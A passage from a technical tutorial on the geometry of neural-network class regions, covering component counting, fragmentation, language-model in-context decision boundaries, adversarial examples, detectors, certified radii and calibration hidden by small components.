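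The decision boundary provides a check on the component count. With two classes and a boundary that never crosses itself, each separate stretch of boundary adds one component to the total. Here the boundary consists of two bent lines, which gives 1 + 2 = 3 components for the two classes together. The number of flat pieces in the boundary, five in this example, is a different quantity. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) describes a method for computing that number and notes that the number does not reflect how long the pieces are or how they fit together.

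### Two mistakes to avoid

Linking parts that touch only at a corner can make the count too low. Suppose class 1 has the score |x₁| and class 2 the score |x₂|. Class 1 scores higher in a wedge on the left and a wedge on the right. The wedges touch only at the origin, where the classes tie, so class 1 has two components. A program that links any parts with a common point would count only one component. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found a related mistake in a published algorithm, which merged linear pieces whenever they touched. They recommend merging pieces only when they share a full face.

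The other mistake is to use pieces that may not be convex. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, which give between three and seven regions for their example network with two inputs and six hidden units. For counting components, we need the full-dimensional pieces on which every hidden unit stays either on or off, because these are always convex. Some definitions merge neighbouring pieces that have the same affine function, which can produce an L-shaped region. A class may then win at both tips of the L but not at its corner, and step 2 would count two separate parts as one.

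### Finding the pieces and their neighbours

*ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) describes a way to list the pieces by starting from a random input and moving from neighbour to neighbour. The method records a string of zeros and ones that shows which hidden units are on at the starting point. It uses linear programming to find the units whose switching points form the walls of the current piece. Flipping the digit of one such unit gives the string of the piece behind that wall. The method repeats this for each new piece until it finds no more.

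Step 3 needs more than a list of strings. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, proves that two networks can have the same list but decision boundaries of different shapes. Masden's algorithm starts from the corners of the pieces and records whether each unit's weighted sum is positive, negative or zero at each corner. For almost all networks, these records determine which pieces share which faces and the exact topology of the boundary.

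Masden applied the algorithm to a network with three inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 8 units, trained to separate points on a ring-shaped surface from points in its middle. In tests on networks with random weights, extra width made the boundary more complex only when the networks were also deeper. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of hidden units but exponentially with the number of inputs.

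### Why exact counting fails for images

A single layer of 100 ReLU units can cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces. With ten inputs, the maximum is about 19 trillion, which would take more than seven months to list at a million pieces per second. With 784 inputs, the maximum is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) reports a running time proportional to the number of pieces and experiments on larger networks than earlier work had handled. Enumeration is still slow when a network has many pieces. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the pieces is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of counting problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network computes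 anything other than a single affine function.

These results concern linear pieces, and counting components can be much easier than listing pieces. The earlier image network, with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units, has 2²⁰⁰ pieces if its weight matrix has full rank. That is too many to list, but the width theorem guarantees that each of the network's class regions has exactly one component.

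For larger networks, an exact calculation is still possible on a two-dimensional slice. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) starts with a polygon in a plane through the input space. Each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into smaller ones. Within each smaller polygon, the units of the next layer switch along straight lines, so the program repeats the cutting layer by layer. The decision boundary consists of straight segments in the final polygons, and steps 2 to 4 of the exact count then give the number of class patches on the slice.

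SplineCam works with convolutions, skip connections, max-pooling and leaky ReLU. It found 132,000 pieces in 134 seconds for a randomly weighted layer with 8,002 inputs and 1,000 units. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future research.

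### Counting patches on a slice through three images

Somepalli et al. used a simpler method that works for any classifier. They chose three training images at random and took the plane through them. They classified a grid of points on a rectangle around the images, with a margin of about 10%, and counted the connected regions with the same predicted class. The average count over 1,000 triplets is the network's fragmentation score.

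How complicated a slice looks depends on the choice of plane. When Somepalli et al. shuffled the pixels of the three images before taking the slices, the slices were nearly uniform. They also proved that if a network's output changes slowly enough, it is almost constant over most arrays of random pixels. A slice far from real images may therefore look simple even if the class regions near those images are complicated.

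To study the effect of size, they trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the number of first-layer channels, k, from 1 to the standard 64. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, test error and fragmentation both peaked at about k = 10, the interpolation threshold. With clean labels, fragmentation had a smaller peak at about k = 7, but test error did not rise.

Somepalli et al. give two reasons to doubt that the extra patches are the pockets that label noise causes. First, the widest networks also fitted nearly all the wrong labels but had far fewer patches. Second, from k = 10 upwards, the typical distance from a mislabelled image to the edge of its region grew, so these pockets became larger while test error fell. Most of the extra patches were therefore unnecessary for fitting the data.

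The fragmentation score combines all classes, so a slice with ten patches may contain ten classes with one patch each. Detecting disconnected regions therefore requires counting the patches of each class separately. The count may also be wrong because a grid of 50 × 50 points can have no point on a bridge or gap narrower than its spacing. Missing a bridge splits one patch in two, and missing a gap merges two patches. For ReLU networks, SplineCam avoids both errors.

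### Fragmentation as a measure of complexity

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, repeated the experiment with a different architecture. They trained networks with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, with either clean labels or 10% of the labels randomised. For each network, they used 500 random triplets of images from the same class and 2,500 points per slice. Fragmentation again peaked near the interpolation threshold, and the peak was higher with the corrupted labels. During training, fragmentation rose and fell with validation error, and the size of the weights did not explain this pattern.

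They also drew slices through the values that the three images produced in a hidden layer. The same peak appeared in every convolutional layer, but fragmentation decreased from one layer to the next.

A class boundary can also look simple because it is measured close to the output. The output layer is a linear classifier of the last-layer features, so the boundary between two classes in the full feature space is flat by construction. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) plots these features for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 along their two main directions of variation. For a fully trained network, the plotted boundary is nearly straight. The plots show that training separates the features of the two classes well, but not how many components either class has among the input images.

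Mouton and colleagues then tested whether fragmentation predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. On a benchmark with eight groups of trained image classifiers, they compared the number of patches with two measures of area: the share of the slice covered by patches that contain none of the three images, and the share assigned to a class other than that of the images. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

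| Measure | Four development groups | Four test groups |
|---|---|---|
| number of patches | 15.87 | 17.01 |
| area of patches without any of the three images | 19.74 | 25.90 |
| area assigned to other classes | 19.96 | 25.94 |
| a measure of distance to the boundary | 29.46 | 27.26 |

Mouton and colleagues conclude that fragmentation can be a useful measure of complexity, but the patch count itself had the lowest average score of the six measures they compared. Its rank correlation with the generalisation gap also varied widely across groups of networks, from 0.83 in the best group to −0.23 in the worst. The area assigned to other classes predicted the gap better on average, although it doesn't measure how many patches there are. A few large patches of the wrong class may therefore matter more than many tiny ones.

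### A slice count can be too high or too low

A slice across both arms of a horseshoe-shaped region shows two patches, but the region has one component, because the arms meet at the bend outside the slice. A slice can also miss a component altogether and so show too few patches.

Cuts through the earlier two-pixel classifier's class region can give both errors, showing too many components or too few. Over all real inputs, the region (p below 0.2, p above 0.8 or q above 1.5) is one horseshoe-shaped component, but a cut along the line q = 0.5 shows two patches. Among valid images, the class has two components, but a cut along p = 0.1 shows only one patch and a cut along p = 0.5 shows none. If we add a third pixel that has no effect on the class, the same cuts become two-dimensional slices with the same counts.

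The error can be large. In the folding network with 512 notches, described earlier, the region below the boundary is connected, but a horizontal line through the notches crosses it in about 500 separate intervals.

The number of patches on a slice is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of components. Two images in the same patch belong to the same component if the patch is computed exactly rather than from a grid, but images in different patches may or may not be connected.

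Slices can look fragmented even when path searches succeed. On a plane, a curve is enough to separate two parts of a class. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, that curve blocks only the paths that stay on the plane, and a path can leave the plane in 3,070 other directions. In Swaminathan and Akgün's loop-filling test, most of the initial surfaces left the class, but moving points off those surfaces was enough to fill every ImageNet loop.

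However, the path tests and the fragmentation experiments used different networks. Fawzi et al. and Swaminathan and Akgün mostly tested standard networks trained on ImageNet. The most fragmented slices came from undersized networks trained on wrong labels, and neither Somepalli et al. nor Mouton et al. searched for paths between the patches. The class regions of those networks may really be disconnected. One could test this by searching for a path between two patches of the same class from one slice.

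### Language models with two-dimensional inputs

Some classifiers have two-dimensional inputs, so a map can cover the full input space within its bounds. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, created such a case with in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each example was a pair of numbers with one of two labels, such as "Foo" or "Bar". The prompt ended with a new pair for the model to label. They repeated this for a 50 × 50 grid of pairs to map the model's class regions.

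In their main test, Zhao and colleagues gave five open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and GPT-4o 128 examples from two classes. A straight line could separate the classes, so neither needed more than one component, but all six models produced fragmented regions. Standard classifiers trained on a task of this kind, including a small neural network and a support vector machine, had smooth boundaries.

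Larger language models tended to be more accurate, but their regions were not clearly smoother. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 256 raised accuracy but left the regions fragmented. With enough examples, two of the models were about as accurate as the standard classifiers. As with the forests that had small pockets, accuracy on test points did not indicate the shape of the regions.

The maps also depended on details unrelated to the task. Reordering the same 32 examples or renaming the labels changed the regions. Zhao and colleagues ran the open models with weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory. Rounding one of them to 4 bits changed its predictions where it had been least certain. A map therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and numerical precision, and another prompt may give a different number of patches.

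### How number formats limit the interpretation

Zhao and colleagues' example prompt uses whole numbers, such as "64 24". As with stored pixel values, we have to choose a permitted step, such as changing one number by 1, before we can count components. If each number can range from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 possible pairs, and a grid of 2,500 points covers a quarter of them, so an isolated square on the map could be a single unusual pair.

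A language model also receives the numbers as tokens, the units of text it processes, rather than as quantities. Llama 2's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so going from 28 to 29 changes one token, while going from 29 to 30 changes two. Llama 3's tokeniser represents a number of up to three digits as one token, so 29 and 30 are separate vocabulary entries. Writing 29 as "29.0" changes the tokens but not the point on the map. Some jumps between classes may therefore result from how the numbers are written rather than from their values.

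Some fine-tuning experiments suggest this. Zhao and colleagues froze the main part of a language model and trained a new input layer that took raw numerical values. This produced smoother regions than training only a new output layer. But the new input layer also learned from 1,000 classification tasks, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number format from that of practice. Practice clearly helped in other tests. After fine-tuning on linear tasks written as ordinary text, Llama 3 also produced smoother regions on curved tasks and on tasks with three or four classes. Fine-tuning a model only on the examples in its prompt did not help.

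### Newer language models

The models on these maps date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Zhao and colleagues also took the label directly from the model's next token, so the model could not reason before answering. Their results are therefore weak evidence about current models, especially those that reason at length first.

More recent research has largely turned to text. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen the same ten examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier and a logistic regression. The models' predictions agreed more when the examples were more relevant to the text being classified. Agreement on individual texts does not determine the shape of the class regions, because two classifiers can agree on every tested text and differ on others.

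Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, regard two-class tests as toy scenarios and treat every possible output text as a separate class. A prompt lies on the decision boundary if its two most likely outputs are equally probable. Their method samples a limited number of outputs for each prompt and compares the two most probable. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has about 10^169,790 decision regions. This is the number of possible outputs, so it doesn't show whether the prompts that lead to any one output form several components.

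Repeating the two-number test on a current model takes 2,500 short queries per map. Drawing several maps, with the examples in different orders and the numbers in different formats, helps separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the prompt. If the model's answers are random, it also helps to query the same points more than once. A patch that appears on only one map probably comes from the prompt or from chance.

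## Judging robustness: adversarial examples and the shape of class regions

Researchers have tried to explain adversarial examples by the shape of class regions. One explanation is that the examples sit in small isolated pockets. Another is that some networks are too narrow to keep the components of a class apart, so they join them through space that belongs to a different class. A third is that class regions are connected but their boundaries run close to almost every image, which is possible because the number of components does not determine an image's distance from the decision boundary. The third explanation fits the evidence best, although pockets and narrow networks can cause errors in particular classifiers.

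### Small isolated pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image, they looked for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong class and kept all pixel values valid. An exact search is impractical, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong class. They found an adversarial example for every image and network they tried. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels.

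Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number, although a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns this comparison into a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and is wrong only on the rational ones. It classifies randomly chosen numbers perfectly, but misclassifies other numbers arbitrarily close to each of them. The paper's objection is that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange classifier.

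A ReLU network can't have a class region that comes arbitrarily close to every input but that random test inputs almost never land in. Each of its class regions consists of finitely many convex parts, so a region that comes arbitrarily close to every input must fill almost the whole space, and random test inputs would nearly always land in it. A network could still have a very large number of small pockets, which might approximate such a region.

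However, Szegedy and colleagues' own measurements show that adversarial examples don't require pockets. The researchers also attacked linear classifiers, whose class regions are convex and therefore have no isolated parts. The table shows the average change needed to make each model misclassify all its training images of handwritten digits.

| Model | Test error | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
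| linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| two hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The linear classifier with the weak penalty was about as easy to fool as the networks.

Adversarial examples also transferred between models. Those made for the linear classifier with the strong penalty caused an error rate of 48.1% in the network with 100 units per layer, while random noise about twice as large caused only 5%. Pockets that arose by chance during training should be in different places in different models, as the small regions near the interpolation threshold were when researchers retrained their networks.

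Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to linear behaviour instead. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixel values, and the weights all have size w but differ in sign. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 0.1 × 784 × w, or 78.4w. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically changes by only 2.8w. An attacker can therefore reach a boundary that random noise almost never reaches, even if the region behind it is half of the space. The paper's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to networks by changing every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the loss.

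Some classifiers have disconnected pockets, for example around mislabelled training images, and an attack on a nearby image may end in one. But attacks succeed on almost every image, so pockets could explain adversarial examples in general only if nearly every image had one nearby. The path searches in CaffeNet also count against this explanation, because they connected every tested adversarial example to an ordinary image of its new class.

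### Bridges through another class

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples because it is too narrow. If a class has two separate parts but the network's width forces its class regions to be connected, the network must join the two parts through a region where images may belong to another class.

An experiment tested this with rotated copies of a single handwritten 1 from MNIST. Images rotated by at most 5 degrees in either direction formed the red class, and those rotated by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the blue class, with 2,000 training images in each. The network had one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units, the greatest width at which the width theorem guarantees connected regions. It classified all the training images correctly. Its weight matrices had full rank, so its blue region had to be connected, even though the blue images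 formed two separate groups.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for a path, classified as blue throughout, between a blue image tilted one way and a blue image tilted the other way. They slightly altered a red image so that the network classified it as blue, then drew a straight line from it to each of the two blue images. The network confidently predicted blue at all of the roughly 10,000 points they checked on each line, although the images in between looked very much like red ones.

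They found a similar path in a network with 200 hidden units trained on all ten digits. The path led from one image of a 5, through an altered image of a 4, to a different-looking 5, and the network confidently classified every image along it as a 5.

These experiments show that such bridges exist, but not that narrowness causes adversarial examples. In both cases, Nguyen and colleagues first made an adversarial example and then drew a path through it. They did not report the same test on a wider network, where the path might have worked equally well. The theorem also doesn't determine where the bridge lies. If it is far from any data, as in the earlier example of a matrix that barely has full rank, it doesn't create adversarial examples near the data.

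Narrowness also can't explain successful attacks on wide networks. Small changes fool CaffeNet, for example, although its architecture allows disconnected regions. A larger network doesn't necessarily have a more distant boundary, either. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared ResNet-50 with the larger WideResNet-70 on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the boundary was about equally close to the images in both networks. The training method affected this distance much more than the architecture did.

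A forced bridge is most likely to do harm when the model has few input variables, because the bridge has little room to avoid the other class. If a small model meets the conditions of the width theorem, it is still worth searching for the bridge and looking at the inputs on it.

### A boundary close to almost every image

Paiton and colleagues measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they approximated the smallest change that altered the predicted class. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50. They also measured how far away the boundary was along 100 random combinations of these directions.

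They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The table shows how accuracy fell as the images moved in the first and tenth directions. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Size of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
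|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

After ordinary training, a change of 0.5 in any of the first ten directions was enough to make the network misclassify every tested image. Even in the 50th direction, the required changes were hard to see.

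Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary stayed close between successful adversarial directions, and that its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added more directions. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated. If the examples lay in small pockets, most combinations of two successful directions would miss them.

This evidence is limited because fifty directions are a small share of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Paiton and colleagues also left out the many random combinations that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, so the results for the ordinary network may cover as few as 40% of the combinations. And a nearby boundary doesn't show that the region behind it is connected. That part of the explanation depends on the path searches and on the loops that Swaminathan and Akgün filled.

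Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 4.4 percentage points. It also flattened the boundary, especially in the directions that the attacks had found. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in networks with ELU, a smooth activation function, because the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. For eight of the ten classes, adversarial training also increased the variety of other classes near the test images.

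Two papers address why the boundary is so close. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of regions naturally produces adversarial examples that change only a few input values. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class with the set of natural images that people recognise as belonging to it. In several image classifiers, the network's set had a dimension orders of magnitude higher than the human set.

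A set that extends in thousands of directions comes close even to unrelated images. Suppose an image is at a distance of 10 from one point of a randomly oriented flat set with k dimensions, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The distance from the image to the nearest point of the set is then about 10 × √(1 − k/3,072), which is 9.97 if k is 20 but only 1.5 if k is 3,000.

The 2026 paper suggests that adversarial examples will remain a problem until networks' sets have as few dimensions as people's. Its measurements and simplified model make this link plausible but don't prove it for real networks.

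### Loss barriers and a detector based on them

If adversarial examples are connected to ordinary images but the class boundary is nearby, straight lines between the two kinds of image should often leave the class. Vrabel and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet on 5,000 pairs of real ImageNet images, five pairs per class, and another 5,000 pairs that each combined a real image with an adversarial example made from an image of a different class. They calculated the loss for the shared class at 250 steps along the line between the images in each pair.

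| Measurement along the line | Two real images | Real image and adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| mean peak loss | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| median peak loss | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| mean rise above the end with the higher loss | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| median rise above that end | 0.47 | 5.30 |

A loss of 1.79 means that the network gives the class a probability of about 17%, and a loss of 5.99 means about 0.25%. The straight line to an adversarial example therefore typically passes through an area where the network gives the class a probability near zero. This doesn't mean that the two images are in different components, because a bent path can avoid that area.

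They used the difference in barriers to build a detector for attacked images. It calculates the loss along a straight line from the image to a stored reference image of its predicted class. It then compares this curve, along with the network's scores, to the curves of known real and attacked images.

Vrabel and colleagues tested the detector on a VGG-16 network against five standard attacks. For each attack, the table compares the detector's accuracy with that of the best of five other detectors.

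| Attack | CIFAR-10, barrier detector | CIFAR-10, best other | CIFAR-100, barrier detector | CIFAR-100, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| BIM (repeated FGSM) | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| PGD (BIM from a random start) | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

The barrier detector performed best in three of the four tests with DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for very small changes. It was weak against FGSM. Vrabel and colleagues explain that FGSM, BIM and PGD only increase the loss for the correct class, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also aim for a specific wrong class, which creates a clearer barrier. But this doesn't explain why the detector recognised BIM and PGD about as well as DeepFool.

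None of the five attacks was designed to avoid the detector. Vrabel and colleagues point out that attackers can easily fool most defences by adapting to them. Someone who knows the reference image could design an attack that also keeps the loss low along the line to it. The algorithm by Balasubramanian and colleagues does something similar, moving one image towards another at nearly constant confidence. If it starts at the reference image and moves towards the attacker's photograph, it should end at an image that looks like the photograph but has no barrier on the line to the reference. Until the detector is tested against such an attack, the results show only that it recognises several standard attacks.

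### Very different images with the same prediction

Balasubramanian and colleagues developed their algorithm to study the opposite of an adversarial example, where an image changes completely but the prediction doesn't. They call the final images blind spots. When the algorithm turns a goose into an apparent terrier that the network still classifies as a goose, the result is also an adversarial example of the terrier photograph. Unlike with most adversarial examples, the network also confidently classifies every image on the straight line between the result and the original goose as a goose.

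Blind spots are easy to find because most directions have little effect on any one score. A score that is linear in d inputs changes along only one direction and stays the same along the d − 1 directions perpendicular to it. In a ReLU network, a line that crosses n linear pieces typically leaves about d − n directions that don't affect the score in any of those pieces. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so even 1,000 pieces would leave more than 149,000 such directions.

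Adversarial training doesn't reliably remove blind spots. The table shows how closely the final images matched the photographs they were moved towards, and the network's confidence in the original class across triangles whose corners are an original photograph and two final images. DeiT-S is a small image transformer.

| Network | Training | Difference from target photograph | Average confidence over triangles | Share of triangle with confidence at most 0.1 below the original's |
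|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.008 | 0.56 | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 0.029 | 0.83 | 79% |
| DeiT-S | ordinary | 0.011 | 0.68 | 67% |
| DeiT-S | adversarial | 0.046 | 0.59 | 43% |

The differences are root mean squares on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.008 is about two grey levels. After adversarial training, the final images matched their targets less closely in both networks. In ResNet-50, however, a much larger part of each triangle kept nearly the same confidence, so the network had become less sensitive to some large changes. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes this problem worse, but most of their measurements for DeiT-S suggest the opposite.

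### Measuring the boundary over a larger area

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated how much decision boundary a network has in an area of input space. They drew 100,000 random points from the area and used FGSM to check which were within a small distance ε of the boundary. For a smooth boundary, the points within ε fill a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's size, so the share of sampled points near the boundary is approximately proportional to that size.

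They used this method to study dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The boundary generally grew with the dropout rate around points where it crosses straight lines between images of different classes. Results for fully connected networks varied between datasets and training algorithms.

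These experiments measured accuracy on new images rather than resistance to attacks. The random points were also quite far from the training images. In the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 values could differ by up to 0.05, so a typical point was about 1.6 away from its image. In the experiments by Paiton and colleagues, a change of 0.25 was enough to fool the ordinary network on almost every image. FGSM can also miss a nearby boundary, which makes the estimated volume too low. A region can also have a very large boundary and still be connected, as in the folding network with 512 notches.

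Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region*, define a decision region as a set of inputs that switch on the same units in a given layer. They compared 947 models and found that those whose training images occupied fewer of these regions in the last hidden layer were usually harder to attack. For example, in one network the number of occupied regions was 99% of the number of training images, while in another with the same architecture and similar accuracy it was 0.7%, and the second network was more robust. Because the paper defines decision regions by active units, its results are not evidence about the number of components in a class region.

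### What certificates and attacks can miss

The ball within a certified radius lies in one component, so it contains no pocket of another class. But the certificate gives no information about components outside the ball.

For example, suppose a classifier for the laboratory values has an unwanted abnormal interval between 4.95 and 5.05. The normal values in the test set are 3.5, 4, 6 and 6.5. The classifier labels all four correctly, and their labels stay the same within a radius of 0.4, just as they would without the unwanted interval. An attack that can change values by up to 0.9 would find abnormal values below 3 and above 7 but would not reach the unwanted interval from any of the four.

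The gaps between certified balls are far larger in image space. If we could certify each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against changes of up to four grey levels in every pixel value, the balls would together cover less than 10^−4,600 of the volume of all valid inputs. Most of the remaining inputs are meaningless noise, but they also include every realistic image that differs from each test image by more than four grey levels in at least one pixel value.

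A larger test set is of limited help. If one in 10,000 real inputs falls in a particular component, a random test set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of missing it. Even if a test image does fall in it, the result looks like any other correct or incorrect prediction and doesn't indicate that the component is separate.

A successful attack shows that the boundary is no farther from the original image than the altered image is, while a certificate shows that the boundary is at least as far away as the certified radius. A failed attack proves neither, because a better attack might succeed.

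A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same under changes up to a set size, but some of those changes may alter the correct answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe an attack by Tramèr and colleagues on an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. The attack altered the digits within this limit so that people saw different digits, and the classifier then agreed with people on only 60% of the images.

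### What to measure and report

1. State the input domain, the scale of the pixel values and the measure of distance. A change of 0.5 could mean half of one pixel's range or a Euclidean distance over the whole image.
2. For each test input, report the smallest successful attack and, if available, the certified radius. Give the median and the lowest tenth of these distances as well as the accuracy at a fixed radius.
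3. If the system has a defence or a detector, include an attack designed with full knowledge of it.
4. For a sample of inputs, look for further adversarial examples at right angles to the first, and report how many directions lead to a nearby boundary.
5. Search for paths from adversarial examples to ordinary inputs of their new class. Report how many searches succeeded, and list the others as unresolved rather than disconnected.
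6. Check for blind spots by moving inputs towards examples of other classes while keeping the model's confidence high. Ask people to label the results.
7. Start some searches away from the test set, for example from rare subgroups, unusual valid inputs and random arrays. Report the number and type of starting points, because a component that none of the searches reached will not appear in the results.

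## Setting thresholds and checking calibration when a class has several components

An average over a whole class can hide the classifier's errors in a small component, even when the test set includes inputs from that component. This matters most for systems that act on the classifier's confidence, such as one that decides automatically when confidence is above 90% and passes all other cases to a person.

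### How an overall check hides a bad component

Neural classifiers usually turn their scores f_k into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e^(f_k) for each class k by the sum of these values over all classes. A classifier is calibrated if its confidences match its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence. Most checks look only at the predicted class. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes stricter versions that also cover the other classes' confidences, but these need far more data.

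Suppose a classifier assigns 1,000 held-out inputs to the same class, each with 95% confidence. The class has a large main component and a small one.

| Group | Inputs | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main component | 950 | 931 | 98% | +3 points |
| small component | 50 | 20 | 40% | −55 points |
| both together | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% | +0.1 points |

The overall check shows almost no error. The main component has 19 times as many inputs as the small one, so its slight underconfidence cancels the small one's severe overconfidence. The usual summary figure, the expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of inputs grouped by confidence. In this example it is only 0.001. *V-ECE* (2026) criticises the ECE for being biased and depending on the number of bins, but even a perfect estimate would miss the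 small component's overconfidence.

Adjusting the confidences afterwards does not help either. Temperature scaling divides all scores by a constant before the softmax, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve from old confidences to new ones. With two classes, both methods give inputs with equal confidence the same new confidence, so they cannot adjust the two components separately.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure what calibration misses with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong). It is the sum of three parts. If accuracy is uniform within each component, they have these values in the example:

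- calibration loss, the error that an overall check can find: 0.000001
- grouping loss, which comes from different accuracies at the same confidence: 0.0160
- irreducible loss, which remains even with the correct probabilities: 0.0306

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that any division of the input space gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because differences within the pieces can only add to the loss. The components form one such division, so the theorem applies to them.

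### Hidden errors in real classifiers

Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for such errors in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. At each confidence level, they used a decision tree to divide images into regions by their features in the network's second-to-last layer. They then measured accuracy in each region on images not used to build the tree. On ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, most networks had substantial grouping loss. After isotonic regression, a ConvNeXt network looked calibrated overall but was strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in the other. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. Calibration data should therefore come from the setting where people will use the classifier.

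Disconnected class regions are probably not the main cause of these errors. Swaminathan and Akgün joined four ordinary photographs within every class of ConvNeXt-Tiny, one of the networks in which Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss. A single component can contain both well calibrated and badly calibrated areas, so checking calibration in each component doesn't replace checking it in other groups.

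The affected areas can also be large. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested 12 language models on four datasets. They trained a map that places inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors of neighbouring inputs to find areas of over- and underconfidence. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset pairs, the calibration error in the worse of these areas exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That area contained 41% of the test examples on average.

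Evidence about small pieces comes mainly from older kinds of classifier. Weiss studied decision trees and rule sets on 30 datasets in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*. On one dataset, the leaves that each correctly classified at most four training examples together accounted for 5.1% of the correct test predictions but 73% of the errors. Errors were concentrated in the smaller leaves on all 30 datasets, although only slightly on some.

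These trees were unpruned. Pruning, which removes unreliable branches, reduced the concentration but did not eliminate it. A small leaf may be part of a larger component, but in a tree, a component with few training examples can only consist of small leaves, so these results are a reason to distrust such components.

### How a threshold splits, merges and deletes components

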